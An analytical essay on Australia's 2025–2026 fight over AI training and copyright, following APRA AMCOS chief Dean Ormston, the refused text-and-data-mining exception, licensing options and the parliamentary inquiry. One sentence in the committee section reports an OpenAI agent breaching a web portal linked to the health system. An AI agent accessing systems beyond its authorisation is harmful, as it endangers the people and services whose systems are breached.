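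Ormston made his best-known reply on 30 September 2025, at a Senate hearing in Canberra. The hearing was part of an inquiry into national cultural policy that had also invited views on AI, according to the Australian Senate's *National Cultural Policy*. He said of the technology companies, "They don't need an exemption. They need a licence." He argued that APRA AMCOS had coped with photocopying and file sharing and could cope with AI, and that all that was missing was a phone call. The Music's *APRA AMCOS On Tech Companies & AI* reported that he also called the Tech Council's position "grand theft".

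The Tech Council's public position was milder. Its chief executive hoped for "a path forward on copyright" that allowed AI training in Australia with appropriate protections for creators. *The Australian Music Industry United*, from the music publishers' body AMPAL, quotes that statement and replies that licensing is the path. It also rejects an exception with an opt-out, comparing it to having to ask strangers nicely to leave your home.

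Ormston had a strong case on music. Publishers and collecting societies already represent large catalogues, so a developer can find them and negotiate. Tushar Apte, a composer and APRA member, told the hearing that he had licensed part of his catalogue to AI platforms. The Commission later classed music as straightforward to license. It gave the example of ElevenLabs, an AI audio company that had signed deals with the publisher Kobalt and with Merlin, which represents independent labels. The deals require ElevenLabs to stop users from putting artists' names or song titles in their prompts.

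A developer who wanted to train on recordings would also have to call the record labels. Ormston was answering for music, but the developers' main difficulty was with other material. A music licence doesn't help a company that wants to train a chatbot on the open web.

He also had little leverage over companies that could train in another country. American courts had not settled whether those companies needed a licence to train in the United States. According to Harlen, a US district court held that training the chatbot Claude was not in itself illegal, but that its developer, Anthropic, had infringed copyright by pirating and storing books for that purpose. Anthropic then agreed to pay US$1.5 billion to settle. The settlement suggested that using pirated copies could be expensive, but it did not establish that developers must pay to train on works they acquire lawfully.

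### The refusal and the final report

On 26 October 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining. She said in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges* that the decision would give creators certainty, and that the technology and creative industries should now find workable solutions together. She asked the Copyright and AI Reference Group (CAIRG) to consider how to license works for AI, among other questions.

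According to APRA AMCOS, Ormston told members in his November letter that the decision was their victory. He wrote that without it, technology platforms could have continued training on their music without consent or payment. Platforms could still do so overseas where local law allowed it. The refusal kept Australia's existing rules for training in place, so the society could still try to sell licences there, but it did not oblige any developer to buy one.

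In its final report, published on 19 December, the Productivity Commission also opposed an exception for now. It argued that an exception might stop licensing markets from developing and weaken the incentive to create new work. Repealing it later might not undo the harm, because models already trained under it would remain in use. The Commission recommended that the government monitor licensing, creators' royalty income and overseas court rulings for three years, and then consider an independent review if the problems persisted.

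This was less of a win for Ormston than it looked, because the Commission objected mainly to the timing. It said most of the current problems with an exception might diminish over time. For instance, if American courts allowed a lot of unlicensed training, an Australian exception might do more to attract investment. The Commission also said an exception might be appropriate if creators' incomes kept growing and the legal uncertainty cleared. By that test, the record revenues that APRA AMCOS announces each year could weaken its case, although total revenue is a poor measure of what a typical songwriter earns.

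In June 2026 Scamps told parliament, in *Adjournment Debate on AI and the Future of the Arts*, of reports that the government was considering a cabinet proposal for the exception it had ruled out.

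## The campaign for paid AI licences in 2026

Ruling out an exception left open how AI companies should get permission to train on Australian works and what they should pay. In October 2025 the Attorney-General's Department put three options to CAIRG and asked for responses by 11 December. The group's steering committee, which includes Ormston and a Tech Council representative, tests ideas and refines questions for the department, according to its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)*.

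### Three ways to pay

One option was to keep voluntary licensing, under which a developer needs permission from each copyright owner or from a society acting for many owners. Another was a new statutory licence, which owners could not refuse. The department also suggested an extended collective licence, according to Thomsons' *The copyright dilemma of AI* (2025). Under this licence, a collecting society would license works by non-members as well as members, unless the owner opted out.

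| Model | Who may refuse | Who sets the price | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licence | Any owner | Developer and owner or society; the Copyright Tribunal can review a society's terms | Developers pay the fee and the expense of finding owners and negotiating |
| Extended collective licence | Owners who opt out | Developer and society, probably with the tribunal as a backstop | Developers pay the fee; owners who object must take steps to opt out |
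| Statutory licence | Nobody | Developer and society, or the tribunal if they can't agree | Developers pay the fee; owners lose the right to refuse |

Negotiating voluntary licences takes time and money, which is hardest on small developers. A statutory licence would be quicker, but local developers might still pay for material that overseas rivals copy for free. An extended licence would be worth less to developers if many owners opted out.

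An AI developer already has some protection against a collecting society that refuses to license its songs or asks too high a price. Milicevic and Giles (2025) explain in *Copyright and AI* that anyone who has difficulty getting a licence from a society can apply to the Copyright Tribunal, even if the society has no scheme for that use. This supports Ormston's argument that the law does not stop AI companies from licensing songs.

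Ormston favours voluntary licensing. In June 2026 he told Noise11 that APRA AMCOS was ready to license but wanted "a real licensing framework, not a carve-out dressed up as a compromise". ARIA (2025) noted that the Productivity Commission had also advised the government to let licensing markets develop without interference.

The Business Council of Australia's *Submission to Attorney-General’s Department’s consultation on copyright and AI* also supported voluntary deals, along with copyright owners' freedom to opt out of AI training. An opt-out implies that developers may use a work unless its owner objects, but Ormston wants them to ask first.

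A statutory licence could bring the society money sooner than the approach Ormston prefers, because developers would no longer need each owner's agreement and would normally pay through a collecting society. But his members would lose the right to refuse, which most of them want to keep.

### What APRA AMCOS can license

Training mainly uses the mechanical right because it involves copying. APRA AMCOS's *Harnessing Data and Digital Technology Interim Report Response* (2025) quotes a study for the European Parliament that calls generative AI training "reproduction, not just analysis". A service that streamed AI output containing a recognisable song would probably need the performing right too.

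AMCOS may not be able to license AI training for everyone Ormston speaks for. It has far fewer members than APRA, and its members can choose which uses it handles. The difference in songs covered may be smaller, because publishers control the mechanical rights of many writers who have not joined AMCOS themselves.

In November 2025 Ormston told members that their responses to the "AI and Music" survey had given APRA AMCOS "a clear mandate". The responses may give it a mandate to lobby, but they do not transfer anyone's rights. Ormston did not say in his letter whether members' existing agreements cover AI training.

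Copyright Agency, which licenses written works, faced a similar question when it extended its business licence to cover employees' use of AI tools. According to its *Managing participation in Annual Business Licence extension*, it thought most members' existing permissions covered the change but still let members opt out. APRA AMCOS could do the same, although training a model is a much bigger step than letting an office worker put an article into a chatbot.

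Publishers can also license developers directly, as Kobalt did with ElevenLabs. If the largest publishers all did so, APRA AMCOS would have a less valuable catalogue to offer.

### The argument with Scott Farquhar

After Australia ruled out a copyright exception, Ormston and Jennifer Brown, chief executive of the Canadian society SOCAN, jointly called for creator protections, according to Noise11's *APRA AMCOS And SOCAN Call For Creator Protections In Artificial Intelligence Era*. Brown was in Sydney for a CISAC board meeting. The two societies represent nearly 400,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, according to The Music. Canada was also facing the question of whether to allow an exception. A common position makes sense because a developer that dislikes one country's terms can train in another.

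At the *Australian Financial Review*'s AI summit in early June, Farquhar said that existing copyright law made it "impossible" to train AI in Australia. Ormston replied on 3 June that this was "simply not true" (APRA AMCOS, 2026). He is right about the law, since a developer can train on anything it has licensed. Milicevic and Giles reported in 2025 that some Australian businesses had announced negotiations or deals for such licences. Farquhar has a better case if he meant training a general-purpose chatbot on the open web.

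Ormston argued, without giving evidence, that the value of AI models comes from professional work such as songs, scores and novels, not from blogs or social media. The claim is plausible for a music generator but less so for a chatbot, whose developer would probably want little from APRA AMCOS except lyrics.

They also disagreed about investment. Ormston said that major AI investments had gone to India, Malaysia and Thailand, where he considered copyright law as strict as Australia's. The society had earlier pointed out that data centre capacity was growing much faster in Malaysia than in Singapore, which has a copyright exception but high power and water costs. This suggests that copyright has little effect on where companies build data centres. It is weaker evidence about where they train models, because data centres can also run finished ones.

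Anthropic made its first Australian data centre deal in September. It will lease part of a proposed A$32 billion complex in Queensland, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026). Anthropic chose to invest without a change in the law, as Ormston would expect. But the deal also fits Farquhar's complaint, because unless the law changes, Anthropic is likely to use the site to run its Claude models and not to train them.

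In his June reply, Ormston also rejected a proposal for AI companies to pay into a one-off fund for creators in exchange for an end to any licensing obligation. He called it "a receipt for a robbery". By July, AI companies were pitching a fund for creatives, and Anthropic was pushing for the right to train AI in Australia before its stock exchange listing, according to So (2026) in *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*.

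Ormston seems to object to a single payment because it would fix the price before anyone knew how much the models would earn. APRA AMCOS also charges a lump sum for its own blanket licences, but those expire, and it can ask for more if the use of music grows.

### The Prime Minister's promise

On 1 July APRA AMCOS led a group of creators to Parliament House to meet the arts minister, Tony Burke. They published an open letter with more than 7,000 signatures asking the government to uphold copyright law, according to AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026).

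Two weeks later the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a new Office of AI and said no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control", as reported in AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). He said this included control over the price and called anything less theft. According to APRA AMCOS, Ormston welcomed the speech as a clear statement that "permission and payment must be sought".

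However, Albanese had not ruled out an opt-out, which a government could describe as a form of control. Rowland's consultation on licensing was still under way. According to Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, said there would be "a stalemate" without government leadership.

On 15 September the independent senator David Pocock tabled confidential consultation documents titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age described two proposals in them. Under one, a company that had signed deals with enough rights holders could train AI on any other Australian material whose owners had not protected it. Under the other, which resembled the extended collective licence, companies' deals with collecting societies would also cover non-members. Creators who wanted to keep their work out of training would have to "digitally protect" it.

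Unlike the exception Rowland had ruled out, both proposals would make developers pay somebody. But under the first, a songwriter not covered by the deals could get nothing. The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called that proposal a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". The government said it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and compensation.

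Opting out would be particularly hard for songwriters because they can block AI crawlers from their own websites but not from every lyrics page, cover version and fan video that contains their songs. In an October letter to Albanese, a group of rights holders argued that opt-outs had failed in the European Union and that registries and technical blocks were impractical, according to the News Media Alliance (2026).

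The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an international lobby group, added that a fund only for Australians would breach Australia's free trade agreement with the United States. That agreement requires Australia to treat American copyright owners no worse than its own. If the fund also had to pay foreign owners, much of the money for music might leave Australia, since most of the songs Australians play are foreign. Ordinary AI licences covering the worldwide catalogue would have the same effect.

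### Has anyone asked for a licence?

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, met Australian officials in the same week that Pocock tabled the documents. She reportedly said the company "isn't ready" to discuss training models locally unless negotiations got past the "copyright barriers". Ormston replied that OpenAI and its rivals were using their size to press governments into dropping the obligation to pay, "one country at a time". He said he wanted models trained in Australia under licence: "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price."

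APRA AMCOS summed up its complaint about OpenAI as "Four years, not one phone call and no intention to pay". In its submission to Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, it claimed that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in those four years.

That broader claim is hard to reconcile with the deals that creative and media groups themselves promoted at Parliament House in March. *Australia backs AI licensing under copyright rules* (Williams, 2026) lists among them Google's agreement with AAP, the Australian news agency, and OpenAI's agreements with The Guardian and News Corp. Some of these may cover the use of news in chatbot answers rather than training, but they are still licences for copyright material.

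Universal, Sony and Warner had also made deals with AI platforms, and Merlin had made one with the music generator Udio. Developers that license recordings also need rights to the songs, so such deals could create customers for APRA AMCOS, unless the publishers license those songs directly.

The narrower claim, that no major AI company has asked APRA AMCOS for a licence, is more credible, because Ormston would know if one had. But the "phone call" is a figure of speech. The Attorney-General's Department lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft alongside APRA AMCOS among the organisations that have taken part in CAIRG or expressed interest. Google briefed the group on how developers train language models. The companies have been willing to discuss policy, which is different from asking for a licence. They also have a reason to wait, since a change in the law might make the material cheaper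 for them.

Anthropic seemed to expect such a change. It told the Joint Select Committee that it understood the government to be considering "some sort of conditional approval", close to authorisation by statute, according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026). The Point belongs to the Australia Institute, which opposes the change. In November APRA launched "Not theirs to take", a campaign against the change, with support from ARIA, The Guardian and the Australian Society of Authors.

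APRA AMCOS has also overstated what the court cases against AI companies establish. In its 2025 submission to the Productivity Commission, it counted 50 copyright lawsuits in the United States, listed cases elsewhere and concluded that the litigation demonstrated "systematic copyright infringement", although lawsuits are allegations and some fail.

The submission also cited the authors' case against Anthropic, which led to the US$1.5 billion settlement. That case was about pirated books, so it gives Ormston good reason to ask developers where they got their copies of songs, but it does not set a price for training on music.

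### The parliamentary committee

Parliament had set up the committee in August 2026. Much of its early advice concerned safety, after an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to the health system. In an October letter to Albanese, the committee also recommended reviewing copyright settings because overseas developers were training AI on Australian work without paying for it, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee's opposition co-chair, Jonno Duniam, said copyright holders needed control and compensation.

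The committee tabled its final report on 24 November. According to Bansal's *AI is learning from creators’ work* (2026), it asked the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies training large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for those that don't comply. It also recommended disclosure of training data. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), APRA AMCOS welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work.

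The payment recommendation was less helpful to Ormston than that finding. The committee did not explain how payment would work, so the government could adopt the recommendation and still choose a statutory licence, which would take away his members' right to refuse to license their work. Read literally, the recommendation also covers only large language models. A music generator may use a different kind of model, yet it competes more directly with songwriters than a chatbot does. The recommendations don't bind the government. Draft legislation is due in early 2027.

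Four days before the report, Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Bansal points out that a payment scheme would let developers train their models for a fee, whereas plaintiffs in a class action would argue that the training should not have happened without consent. A successful claim would strengthen Ormston's position in negotiations.

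### What licences can't fix

Even a good Australian licence would not cover models that companies train overseas and sell to Australians. Ormston's answer is to work through CISAC with societies in other countries. In June, APRA AMCOS asked its members in *AI and copyright* (2026) to sign the Paris Commitment, a declaration supporting creators' rights. The declaration can't make anyone pay, but if courts or governments elsewhere required licences, the local societies could collect the fees and pass on the Australian share, as they already do with radio royalties.

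Copyright also leaves out much First Nations knowledge. It generally protects a work by an identifiable author for a limited time, while a community may have held a traditional song for generations. A developer might not need a licence to use the song itself, though a modern recording of it could still be protected. If APRA AMCOS licensed a new arrangement, the fee would go to the registered writer or publisher, not necessarily to the community.

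Ormston has told members that the AI debate is also about protecting Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property, which includes traditional knowledge and cultural expressions. In its 2025 submission, the society argued that a copyright exception would conflict with the Productivity Commission's own 2022 recommendation for new cultural rights legislation covering Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander visual arts and crafts. That is a fair criticism of the Commission, but refusing an exception only preserves existing copyright protections. Communities would still need the new legislation to control material that copyright doesn't cover.

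A training licence also would not stop AI-made tracks from competing for streaming income. Services usually divide a pool of money according to plays, so each play of an AI track can reduce what other songs earn. The society's submission cited research by the streaming service Deezer, which found that fully AI-generated music made up almost 30% of the tracks uploaded to it each day. Royalties depend more on the share of plays, which could be much lower if few people listen to those tracks.

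The society argued that an exception would encourage mass production of AI music, but a licensed generator could also flood streaming services. The society's best answer is to attach conditions to the licence. It cited ElevenLabs' deals with Kobalt and Merlin, which restrict what users can ask for, as examples of terms that protect creators. To protect streaming income, a licence might also have to limit where users can release the tracks they make, or give songwriters a share of what those tracks earn.
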